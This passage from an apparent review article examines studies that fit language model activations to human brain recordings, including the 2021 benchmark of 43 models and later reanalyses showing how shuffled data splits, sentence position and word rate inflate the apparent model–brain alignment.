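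Two other results show how easily a regression can find information in activations that predicts brain responses. Language model activations predicted responses even in the early visual cortex. Caucheteux and King think this happened because activations contain information about a word's position in its sentence, which correlates with visual events such as the blank screen between sentences. Untrained models, with random weights, also reached a correlation of 0.019 in fMRI, about 40% of the trained model's. A network that has learned nothing about Dutch still gives different words different vectors and mixes in information from the preceding words, which is enough to predict part of the response.

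The MEG recordings show roughly when each kind of feature matched the brain responses. Features from a network trained to recognize printed words fitted best about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. The extra contribution of word embeddings peaked at around 400 milliseconds, and that of context at about one second. By then the next word had been on the screen for a third of a second, so the late effect can't be clearly attributed to one word. Caucheteux and King suggest that complicated sentences slowed their readers down.

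In this study, models "converge" on the brain if those that are better at predicting words are also better at predicting brain responses. Across all the saved models and layers, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, and in the middle layers it was above 0.8 for both. The 2021 benchmark of 43 models found a similar relationship.

The word "partially" in the title mostly refers to the results for the best models. Among models trained to predict the next word, the fMRI fit peaked at 0.056 for those that guessed right 32% of the time. The most accurate models, which guessed right 46% of the time, fitted the brain responses significantly worse. Caucheteux and King speculate that next-word prediction is the wrong objective, or at least an incomplete one, because the brain may also predict further ahead and at the level of whole phrases. They add that people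 learn from far less text than models do, and learn it in real situations. The paper doesn't claim that some known fraction of the brain's processing matches the models'. Although its title mentions "algorithms", the study compares representations, which it defines as information that a linear regression can read out. It doesn't test whether models and people go through the same steps.

### From one language to another

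Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether the match between model activations and brain responses depends on the sounds or grammar of one language. If it did, a regression fitted to speakers of that language should fail on speakers of another. Their study, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026, included speakers of 21 languages, who listened to *Alice in Wonderland*. According to MIT's account of the work, *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026), they used multilingual language models, which represent sentences from many languages in one numerical format, so a regression fitted to one language can take sentences in another as input. The Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that a regression fitted to French speech predicted part of the response to Vietnamese (Venzhega, 2026, *Ученые сообщили о сходстве реакции мозга на разные языки*).

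French and Vietnamese are unrelated, and Vietnamese uses pitch to tell words apart, so the regression can't have relied on something peculiar to French. The researchers think it relied on something related to meaning. That is plausible, but transfer alone doesn't establish it, because a text and its translation also share simpler properties. A long French sentence is usually long in Vietnamese too, and a rare word usually has a rare translation.

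The study is also mainly about how similar human brains are to one another, and it uses the language model as a common reference for comparing them. Veerakone writes that large language models "interpret language much like the human brain". The experiment would work even if that were false, because it only needs a system that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*, used three BERT models, each trained on only one language: English, Chinese or French. 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 28 French speakers listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language, which lasted about 100 minutes. The researchers fitted a regression to each listener's recordings from eight parts of the book and used it to predict the recording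 for the ninth. They then compared predictions across languages, for example comparing the prediction for an English listener with the French listeners' average recording at the same sentence.

The predictions worked between languages in nearly all the areas where they had worked within one language. These included the language areas and regions that help people follow a narrative, such as the precuneus. Accuracy dropped slightly overall, and significantly in the early auditory cortex and superior temporal gyrus, which process the sounds of speech. The brain maps for predictions within and between languages correlated at 0.974, which means that the same areas were predicted well or badly in both maps. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the predictions.

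In this test, the English BERT never processes the French text. The test shows that English and French listeners respond similarly to the same story, and that the model's activations capture part of what their responses have in common. Zada and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Honey and colleagues that had found this similarity between listeners without a language model. When English speakers heard a story in Russian, which they didn't understand, their brain activity matched that of Russian listeners only in the auditory cortex. When each group heard the story in its own language, their activity also matched in temporal, frontal and parietal areas.

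Zada and colleagues also compared the language models with each other. They rotated one BERT's sentence vectors to line up with another's, using half of the sentences, and correlated the vectors for the other half. The correlation was higher than for untrained models by 0.054 in the first layer and 0.154 in the later middle layers. So models trained on text in different languages learn to arrange sentences in similar ways, though the similarity is weak and part of it may come from the topics people write about online in all three languages.

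In another analysis, they took regressions fitted with multilingual BERT vectors for the listener's own language and replaced those vectors with ones from translations of the book into dozens of other languages. The closer a language's vectors were to the French ones, the better they predicted French listeners' brain responses (r = 0.79). This result mostly reflects how multilingual BERT arranges languages, because a linear regression gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Once it works for French, it will almost inevitably work better for vectors near the French ones, such as the Italian ones, than for distant ones.

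Zada and colleagues found that sound carries over between languages as well as meaning. When they added features from Whisper, a speech recognition model, its representations of the sound predicted responses across languages, especially in the early auditory cortex. English, French and Chinese share 19 speech sounds in their data. The researchers warn that they used a single children's book, professionally translated to preserve the meaning, which would make the languages look more alike than they do in ordinary use.

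Bilingual people allow a more direct comparison, because the same brain processes both languages. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*, scanned people reading stories in English and Chinese. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way in both languages, with finer, systematic differences.

### Shared information and its causes

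Decoding studies work in the opposite direction, from brain recordings to text. Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth (2023) fitted encoding models to recordings from three people who had each listened to 16 hours of stories. A language model then proposed possible wordings for a new story, and the decoder kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the recording. It often recovered the gist, but seldom the exact words. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, an article from the US National Institutes of Health, that the decoder worked only for the person it was trained on and that people could defeat it by silently naming animals. The recordings must contain much information about what a story means. The fluent sentences are weaker evidence of what the recordings contain, because a language model wrote them.

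Toneva and Wehbe carefully state the inference behind all this work: if a layer accurately predicts activity in a brain region, it "shares information" with that region. This can imply very little, as their own MEG recordings of three readers show. From about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, the number of letters in the word and ELMo's vector for it predicted some of the same activity over the visual cortex. The vector and the visual cortex both carry information about word length, but only because ELMo and the reader received the same word. The visual cortex responds to the word's size on the screen, while ELMo computes the vector from the word's spelling.

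In a story, a word's length, its rarity, its place in the sentence, the topic and the emotional tone all change together, so researchers who only record responses to the story can't vary one while holding the others constant. They can control for simple features in the regression, but only those they think of and can measure. When activations computed with context predict a frontal area's responses better than activations for single words do, the model and the brain may both be building up the meaning of the sentence. Or both may be responding to a change of topic or the approaching end of the sentence. These alternatives are hard to dismiss because the effects are small. Context added at most 0.016 to the correlation in the regions that Caucheteux and King list, so an overlooked feature with only a weak effect on the brain could account for the improvement.

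## The 2021 benchmark of 43 models and its reanalysis

Early studies usually compared one or a few language models with a single set of brain recordings, which made it hard to tell why some models fit better than others. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, scored 43 models on three datasets using the same procedure. They concluded that the best models predict almost as much of the brain's response to sentences as any model could. They also argued that the brain's language system, like those models, is optimized for prediction. The study became the most cited of its kind, and other groups reused its data and methods.

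### What the benchmark measured and found

The 43 models included three static embeddings, two recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs) and 38 transformers. Some transformers, such as GPT2-XL, are unidirectional, so each token receives information only from earlier tokens. Others, such as BERT, are bidirectional and use the words on both sides. Schrimpf and colleagues used brain recordings from earlier experiments, keeping only the data from the language network.

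| Recordings | People | Material | Data points | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 10 | 168 short passages in two experiments | 384 and 243 sentences | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| ECoG, reading sentences | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words | 416 words | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes | 1,317 images | 0.20 | 32% |

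These datasets are small. The passage experiments provide a few hundred data points, one for each sentence, whereas Antonello and colleagues fitted their regressions to about 33,000 brain images per listener. A GPT2-XL activation has 1,600 numbers, so there were far more features than sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues nevertheless used ordinary regression, without the penalty that helps keep ridge regression from fitting noise.

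They fitted each regression to 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20% and repeated this five times. A model's score was its best layer's correlation between predicted and measured responses, divided by the noise ceiling. The scores near 100% therefore correspond to modest raw correlations. With a ceiling of 0.32, a perfect score means the model explains about 10% of the variance in the recordings. In the ECoG data, a perfect score means about 3% of the variance. For the stories, GPT2-XL's correlation was about 0.06, which is less than half a percent of the variance. The ceilings are also uncertain, because they come from the extrapolation between people that Maier and colleagues later criticized for setting the limit too low.

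Schrimpf and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. The better predictors also had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that were better at next-word prediction also better predicted how long 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories (r = 0.67). The researchers took these results as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

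Their most surprising result was that an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average across the three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture itself produces somewhat brain-like representations, much as evolution may have given the human cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn. The number of features could not explain the result, because a random static embedding of the same size scored below 15%. But a static embedding doesn't encode where a word or sentence stands in the text, so this check couldn't rule out position as the explanation.

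### A set of features without any language

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits. To measure how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built the language-free features mentioned earlier, which they called the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model. They gave each sentence a row and a column in a table, and filled its row with a 1 in its own column and 0 everywhere else. Then they blurred the numbers within each passage so neighboring sentences shared some of their values. Two passages of three sentences each would look something like this (the weights are invented).

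| Sentence | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, first | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage A, second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage A, third | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Passage B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Passage B, third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose the first and third sentences of passage A are in the training set and the signal was high for both. The regression gives positive weights to the first three columns, so it also predicts a high signal for the second sentence. If all of passage B is in the test set, its three columns contained only zeros during training, so the regression has no data to fit their weights and predicts the average. The features therefore score zero on contiguous splits by design, and any success on shuffled splits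 comes from the way the data were divided.

On shuffled splits, these features beat GPT2-XL in both passage experiments. Feghhi and colleagues also calculated how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the simpler features could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) / R² of GPT2-XL

The share was 81.5% in the experiment with 384 sentences and 62.7% in the one with 243. It was 56.8% for the ECoG recordings, perhaps because that signal changes faster, which makes the responses to consecutive words less alike. The effect was strongest for the stories, where the autocorrelation features had an R² over 100 times as high as GPT2-XL's.

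The sentences of a passage share a topic, and if the brain responds to the topic, features that only mark which passage a sentence belongs to will pick up that response too. So these percentages don't mean that most of GPT2-XL's score came from scanner noise. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) say in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that part of what these features predict is probably linguistic. With shuffled splits, though, nobody can tell how large that part is.

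Shuffling raised some scores more than others, which can distort comparisons between layers and models. In the passage experiments, it nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The earliest and latest layers did best on shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best on contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in the larger experiment and −0.764 in the smaller. (The 2021 paper reports that middle layers did best, but Feghhi and colleagues say the scores released with its code show the opposite, and they could not explain the discrepancy.) In the ECoG data, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62.

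### Why untrained models scored above chance

The activations of an untrained GPT2-XL still contain information about a sentence's length and its position in the passage. Feghhi and colleagues traced each kind of information to a specific part of the network.

Information about sentence length comes from the MLP blocks. These apply the GELU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. If the inputs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the outputs average about 0.28. This shifts every token's vector in a similar way. Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence by the sum of its tokens' vectors, so a 20-token sentence has about twice the total shift of a 10-token one, and a regression can estimate the sentence's length from the sum.

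GPT-2's activations reflect position because the model adds a different vector to the token at each place in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but the 30th token gets the same vector in every passage. Sentences that come third in their passages therefore have partly similar activations, even if they have no words in common.

To test this explanation, Feghhi and colleagues used five features, four marking a sentence's position and one giving its number of words. On contiguous splits, these features predicted brain responses better than the untrained network did, and adding the network to them did not improve the average prediction. The features accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller. After correction for multiple tests, the untrained network did not contribute significantly in any voxel. In the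 ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence was enough to match the untrained network's predictions.

This is strong evidence against the claim about architecture, at least for these data. The untrained network does predict brain responses, but so would almost any system that adds up words and tracks their order. Caucheteux and King also found that untrained models predicted the responses of their Dutch readers above chance. Sentence position may explain part of that result too, although nobody has repeated the five-feature test on their recordings.

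### What training adds

The results for trained models are harder to explain with simple features. Feghhi and colleagues started with sentence length and position, then added a static embedding for each content word, a "sense" embedding, which distinguishes a computer mouse from the animal, and finally a representation of sentence structure. To make this last representation, they replaced the content words of a sentence, ran 100 of the resulting sentences through GPT2-XL and averaged the activations. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the features accounted for at each step, on contiguous splits.

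| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Static embeddings left about 19% and 10% of GPT2-XL's fit unexplained, and word senses and sentence structure together accounted for about half of the first remainder and most of the second. The static embeddings contained a little context, because the researchers averaged them from a transformer's contextual embeddings and replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to. But ordinary GloVe embeddings of the unaltered text did about as well, accounting for 85.4% and 90.1% of the fit. Most of GPT2-XL's fit to these readers' brain responses can therefore be explained without a model of context.

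GPT2-XL itself produced the representations of sentence structure in the last row. Their success shows what kind of information helps to predict the brain, but not that something simpler than a language model would be enough. The importance of the remainder is also hard to judge, because GPT2-XL's total R² was only 0.032 in the larger experiment, and a regression on a few hundred noisy data points may miss real effects of context.

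### The wider reanalysis

Hadidi and colleagues extended the work to 45 models, 36 of them from the original benchmark, and analyzed all three datasets in detail. They used ridge regression and contiguous splits, and compared three ways of reducing the token vectors for each measurement to a single vector: taking the last one, averaging them and summing them.

That last choice strongly affected which type of model looked more brain-like. Schrimpf and colleagues had represented each sentence of the passages by its last token, which was always a period, and had concluded that unidirectional transformers like GPT-2 were the most brain-like. When Hadidi and colleagues used the last token, about half of their comparisons between a unidirectional and a bidirectional transformer significantly favored the unidirectional one. When they averaged or summed the tokens, fewer than 10% did. A plausible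 reason is that only the final token in a unidirectional model can draw on the whole sentence, so it holds much of the useful information, while a bidirectional model can spread that information over all the tokens. With the best method for each model, neither type was consistently better, and recurrent networks did about as well as transformers.

On contiguous splits, the link with next-word prediction also disappeared unless the comparison included the two static embeddings, GloVe and word2vec. These ignore context, so they predict the next word poorly, and their brain scores are low. Two such outliers are enough to produce a correlation across the whole set. Among the 34 models that use context, Hadidi and colleagues found no significant relationship in any of the three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that the relationship also held within each class of model. When Hadidi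 and colleagues tested unidirectional and bidirectional models separately, they found only one significant correlation, for unidirectional models on the passages with the last-token method.

One result from 2021 did replicate. Every model with contextual embeddings predicted brain responses better than the static embeddings did, on all three datasets. But this advantage may not come from the meaning of the context. Hadidi and colleagues built features containing only position and word rate (the number of words per sentence or per brain image). These features predicted responses as well as static embeddings on the passages, about as well as the contextual models on the ECoG data, and better than the contextual models on the stories. In the stories, the useful signal was a ramp in brain activity at the start of each recording. Antonello and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in the first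 100 seconds of their stories and left that part out of their tests.

Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the ECoG data and nearly all of it in the stories. For the passages, position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for over 85%. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions in 3.4% of voxels for the passages, 4.7% of electrodes for the ECoG data and none of the brain regions for the stories. Three other models (RoBERTa-Large, Llama and the recurrent network RWKV) gave similar results.

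These controls may well remove real language processing along with the confounds. In the ECoG experiment, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, which the researchers who collected the data interpreted as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words predicts this rise well, but the rise could still reflect language processing. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the brain is responding to position itself or to linguistic content that changes with position. The problem is worse for the passages, where position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what the representation of sentence structure explained. Because these features overlap so much, the recordings cannot support either favorable or skeptical conclusions about which aspects of language the models and the brain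 share.

Hadidi and colleagues also warn that noise and small samples put large models at a disadvantage, since a regression with thousands of features is more likely to overfit than one with five. The percentages for the stories are unstable because GPT2-XL explained almost nothing in the story data. The team used the test data to choose each model's best layer, as in the 2021 study, but using separate validation data gave nearly identical results.

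In a review of the literature, Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Several drew conclusions of wide interest from the same three datasets, for example that models fit the brain well after training on only about as much text as a child hears. On shuffled splits, features built from no text do about as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL, so a high score is little evidence of how much text a model needs. Among 28 studies that used other brain recordings, only one used shuffled splits.

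### Replies to the criticism

Schrimpf's group has corrected a different mistake in the benchmark. The researchers had given the language models each passage with all the earlier passages on the same topic as context, in a fixed order, but the people in the scanner had read the passages in random order. In the notes that accompany their code, Schrimpf and colleagues write that the error does not affect the published results, because scores with the correct context correlate very closely with the original ones. This check doesn't address the objections about shuffled splits, position or word rate.

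The most detailed reply came from outside the group, in Nastase's (2025) *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He called the preprint of the wider reanalysis "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps, but he mainly worried that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. He compared it to earlier corrections in brain imaging that were sound but that people used to dismiss far more work than they applied to.

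Nastase checked papers from several groups and found that most had divided their data properly. His examples include Caucheteux and King, Huth's group, his own collaborators, and Toneva's group, which separates whole scanner runs. Hadidi and colleagues later found that only one study in 28 had divided its data improperly, which supports his finding. He added that controlling for word rate was not new either, since Huth and colleagues had done so in 2016.

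Nastase also found the three datasets odd. They involve ten, five and five people, and two of them use isolated sentences or short, somewhat artificial passages, which may give a language model little chance to use context. An effect that doesn't appear in these datasets could still exist elsewhere. He cites two studies in which models that were better at next-word prediction did fit brain responses better. Caucheteux and King's study had about 100 people. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* had few participants, but each listened to five hours of stories.

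Nastase also objected to the choice of voxels. The test that locates the language network selects voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to nonsense, but an encoding model needs voxels whose responses differ from one sentence to the next. If a voxel responds strongly but equally to every sentence, there is no variation for the sentences' features to predict. Nastase suggested that this selection might favor simple features like position. Hadidi and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations, but note that responses in the language network do vary reliably between sentences. Nastase also asked whether slow drifts in the scanner's signal had helped the autocorrelation features. This is less of a concern because the original researchers had already filtered out such drifts in both fMRI datasets.

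The published paper is more cautious than the 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which attributed "many impactful yet unreliable findings" to bad methods. The published version says that spurious alignment "can emerge" from such methods, and its abstract adds that many studies avoid the problem. Hadidi and colleagues now describe the evidence on next-word prediction from other datasets as mixed but leaning positive.

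That seems a fair description. The 2021 benchmark's best-known conclusion, that models which predict the next word better also fit the brain better, may turn out to be right, but the benchmark's own data no longer support it, so anyone who believes it has to rely on other studies. The claim about untrained models is in more doubt, because there is now a specific and more mundane explanation for it. The reanalysis doesn't affect the finding that activations predict brain responses in larger datasets. There is also some evidence that such correlations don't come merely from having thousands of features. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) still found correlations between language models and fMRI responses after reducing the number of dimensions.

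### Stricter controls on other recordings

Two preprints from 2026 applied much harsher controls to other recordings. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used intracranial recordings of people watching films or listening to a podcast, and MEG recordings of people listening to stories. He examined 146 comparisons between models and brains, and each had to pass four tests:

- The activations had to predict new brain data better than simple features and better than the strongest of up to eight control sets.
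- The model's pattern of fit across recording sites had to resemble the brain's own pattern more closely than the controls did.
- Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as sentence boundaries, had to damage the prediction of the matching brain responses in particular.
- The result had to be large relative to how reliable the recordings were.

None of the 146 comparisons passed any of the tests. To show that a pass was possible, Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and the procedure detected it. He also replaced the language model with a set of brain recordings. In the film data, recordings from one session passed the second test when compared with recordings from another. In the podcast data, one person's recordings did not pass when compared with another person's, so we can conclude very little from a language model's failure on those data.

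The choice of controls explains part of the result. Some controls were random numbers with the same autocorrelation as the activations, which is a sensible check. Others came from the language model itself, such as activations from a different layer or activations computed without the earlier sentences, and these still contain a lot of information about language. If they predict the brain as well as the original activations do, then the exact layer or the longer context doesn't matter much, but the model may still have plenty in common with the brain. Taking the strongest of several noisy controls also favors whichever one scored high by luck. Jia acknowledges that his controls can absorb real language-related signal, and describes the procedure as deliberately conservative.

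The 146 comparisons also make the study sound broader than it is. All but 12 of them used MEG recordings from the same 11 people. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The tests were not independent, since no comparison could pass the third test without first passing the prediction test.

Six weeks later, Jia reanalyzed the same three sets of recordings in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, with eight models and more complete data for the comparisons. Of 432 combinations of model, layer and other settings, 67 passed a test of prediction alone, which included the comparison with the strongest control. All 67 came from the intracranial recordings. Eighteen of them used the models' embedding layer, which contains no context, so those 18 are not evidence for contextual processing. The increase from zero passes to 67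 shows how much such counts depend on the data and settings a researcher includes.

The per-participant correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.006 for the films, 0.003 for the podcast and almost exactly zero for MEG. None of these averages differed reliably from zero. On average, the activations did worse than the strongest control in all three datasets. Jia concludes that language models predict brain responses usefully in some places and for some settings, but that the evidence doesn't show shared organization or computation.

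With correlations this close to zero, the analysis may not have been able to detect a normal effect. The average MEG correlation in Caucheteux and King's much larger study was 0.041, and the contributions of word embeddings and context peaked at around 400 milliseconds and one second, respectively. Jia's MEG analysis averaged the signal from 100 to 250 milliseconds after each word. The timing may differ because the people in his data were listening rather than reading, but this window probably ended before most of the response to meaning had begun.

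## What changes the fit: comparing and altering the models

A single model's score can have many explanations, because almost anything that changes over the course of a story can help predict brain responses. Comparing several models on the same recordings can rule some of these out. Sentence lengths and scanner drifts are the same for every model, so a difference in fit is more likely to come from the models themselves. These comparisons are the most direct evidence about what pretraining does. Researchers have varied model size and the amount and language of the training text, and some have deliberately reduced the fit to see what else changes.

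### Larger models

The main finding of Antonello and colleagues' fMRI study was that fit improves with the logarithm of model size:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by the same amount, so growing a model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters helps as much as growing it from 1 billion to 10 billion. In the data, the improvement stopped at about 30 billion parameters.

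Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, found the same kind of curve with ECoG. Ten patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters from four families, and tested each regression on a contiguous segment of the podcast left out of the fitting. Fit rose with the logarithm of model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then leveled off.

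Models from different families also differ in design and training text. Hong and colleagues therefore looked separately at four GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and share the same training text. The larger models predicted brain activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the 160 electrodes. The larger models also predicted the next word of the podcast better, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of skill at prediction.

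The leveling off may come from the recordings. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models learn rare patterns of language that hardly occur in the podcast's 5,000 words. Scores fell when they fitted the regressions to only part of the podcast, so a longer recording might reveal further gains. The regression is also harder to fit for large models, because their activations have up to 8,192 numbers per word, which exceeds the number of words in the podcast. In the public reviews of *Scale matters*, an earlier version of the study, one reviewer thought the scores appeared to decline after 13 billion parameters. Overfitting could cause such a decline even if the models' representations kept improving.

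For each electrode, Hong and colleagues kept the best score over all layers and 161 time lags, which slightly favors models with many layers. Larger models might also score higher because they give the regression more features. To check this, they reduced every model's activations to 50 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The logarithmic curve remained, but all the scores were much lower, and the same reviewer noticed that the large models seemed to lose most. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, instead took 128 numbers from each model's activations, and size then no longer reliably predicted fit. Both methods keep a smaller share of a large model's activations than of a small one's, so neither is neutral. The safest conclusion is that a linear regression can extract more brain-relevant information from larger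 models, up to a few billion parameters. It is unclear whether that information is in a more brain-like form.

### The amount of training

The developers of the Pythia models released copies saved throughout training, so researchers can track how the fit to brain responses develops. AlKhamissi and colleagues used eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training. They scored the models on five sets of brain recordings, always testing on entire topics or stories left out of the fitting. They used the 128 activations in each model that distinguished sentences most strongly from nonwords, which they found with a version of the test that locates the language network in the brain.

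For roughly the first 128 million tokens of training, the fit was barely different from an untrained model's. It then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and leveled off or declined, so more than 97% of the training added little or nothing to the fit. The timing was similar in small and large models.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared this curve with the growth of the two kinds of competence that Mahowald and colleagues distinguish. They measured formal competence with tests of grammar, many of which check whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the faulty one. They measured functional competence with six tests of science knowledge, common sense and social reasoning. Grammar scores leveled off at about 4 billion tokens, while the other scores kept rising throughout training. Grammar scores also predicted the brain fit over the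 course of training significantly better than the other scores did.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that formal competence "actively drives" the fit early in training. The evidence is weaker than that wording implies, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate. While a model is learning grammar, it is also learning which words are common and which have related meanings. This knowledge of single words could produce the same curve, and static embeddings accounted for most of GPT2-XL's fit to the passages that Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed. The fit also began to rise before the grammar scores did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that grammar drives it. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the tests hide gradual progress because they score each answer only as right or wrong.

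The plateau is easier to explain because the recordings came from the language network, which responds little when people reason or calculate. Getting better at science questions would therefore not obviously help a model predict that network's responses.

But the fit may not level off so early in every dataset. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) compared the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at different points in training with brain recordings from three people, who each heard about 20 hours of stories. The fit grew between the first checkpoint, at roughly 2 billion tokens, and the end of training. They used the full activations and averaged over the whole cortex. The plateau that AlKhamissi and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect their smaller datasets, their use of 128 features or their focus on the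 language network.

The amount of training also matters. A child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence, while the Pythia models were trained on more than two thousand times as much text. If a good fit required that much text, the models would be a poor guide to how people acquire language. *Artificial neural network language models predict human brain responses to language* (Hosseini et al., 2024) reported a strong fit after training on about as many words as a child hears. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues tested two models at four points in training, using only the passages from the 2021 benchmark.

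Hadidi and colleagues count that result among those based on shuffled splits. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, on the same passages, holding out whole topics instead of shuffling halved the raw score of trained models. With these stricter splits, they also saw almost no improvement by 128 million tokens of training, about as many words as a child encounters growing up.

That doesn't quite refute Hosseini and colleagues, because an early checkpoint from a very long training run has seen each text about once, whereas a model trained only on a small collection can go through it many times and learn much more from it. A fair test would be to train models fully on about as much language as a child encounters and score them on stories not used in the fitting.

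### Prediction or general features

Schrimpf and colleagues argued in 2021 that models fit the brain because both are optimized for prediction. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' data, fit improved along with next-word prediction only up to about 2 billion tokens of training. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting text without fitting the brain better. Early in training, the models that fitted the brain best also gave low probabilities to words that people read slowly. This relationship faded at about the same point, and in the larger models it later reversed.

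Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offer a different explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* Predicting text is difficult, and a network can do it well only by discovering features of language that are also useful for many other tasks. The brain needs those features too, so better predictors would tend to fit it better even if it didn't learn by prediction. A network trained on an equally difficult task other than next-word prediction should also fit well.

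Cheng and colleagues compared the layers within each of six language models. A model's layers share the same training text and objective, so differences between them must come from what each layer does. Surprisal, a layer's average error in predicting the next token, fell steadily toward the last layer, but the layer that best predicted brain responses was only 40% to 70% of the way through the model.

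Cheng and colleagues also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, using 10,000 snippets of ordinary text. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a layer's vectors may contain thousands of numbers but lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension usually peaked in the middle layers, near the point where simple classifiers could most easily read out information about meaning and grammar.

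The table gives rank correlations with brain fit across all layers of the six models. If better prediction explained the fit, the correlation with surprisal would be close to −1.

| Property of the layer | fMRI | ECoG |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Cheng and colleagues put both properties into one statistical model, which also covered three speech models. Surprisal explained nothing further about the fMRI fit, but it still explained a little of the ECoG fit.

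High dimension alone doesn't produce a good fit. Cheng and colleagues built random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the language models' layers, but the correlation between these features and the fMRI responses never got much above 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1. The researchers therefore treat high dimension as a sign that a layer represents many useful features of language. Dimension doesn't show which features those are, so "abstraction" in the paper's title remains a fairly loose explanation.

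The study also can't rule out a role for the training objective. Training to predict the next word shaped every layer, including the middle ones, and the last layers use what the middle ones compute. The results count against the idea that the brain resembles the part of the model closest to its prediction, but they don't show that a model could develop equally good middle layers without learning to predict. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern. The best layer was about three-quarters of the way through the smallest GPT-Neo model, but in the first quarter of the largest for most electrodes. Larger models seem to compute the useful representations early and use the remaining layers for something that fits the brain less well.

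*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) extended the result to conversation, using fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers talking with someone outside the scanner. Intrinsic dimension again tracked the fit across layers, both when participants spoke and when they listened, as long as the model received at least four seconds of earlier dialogue.

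The result did not appear in another large dataset. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used the same *Little Prince* recordings as Zada and colleagues, from 112 listeners in three languages. They held out whole scanner runs and took activations mainly from multilingual BERT. Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension tracked how the fit varied across layers. For most pairs of layers, the fit didn't differ significantly in most brain regions, even though the activations changed steadily from layer to layer.

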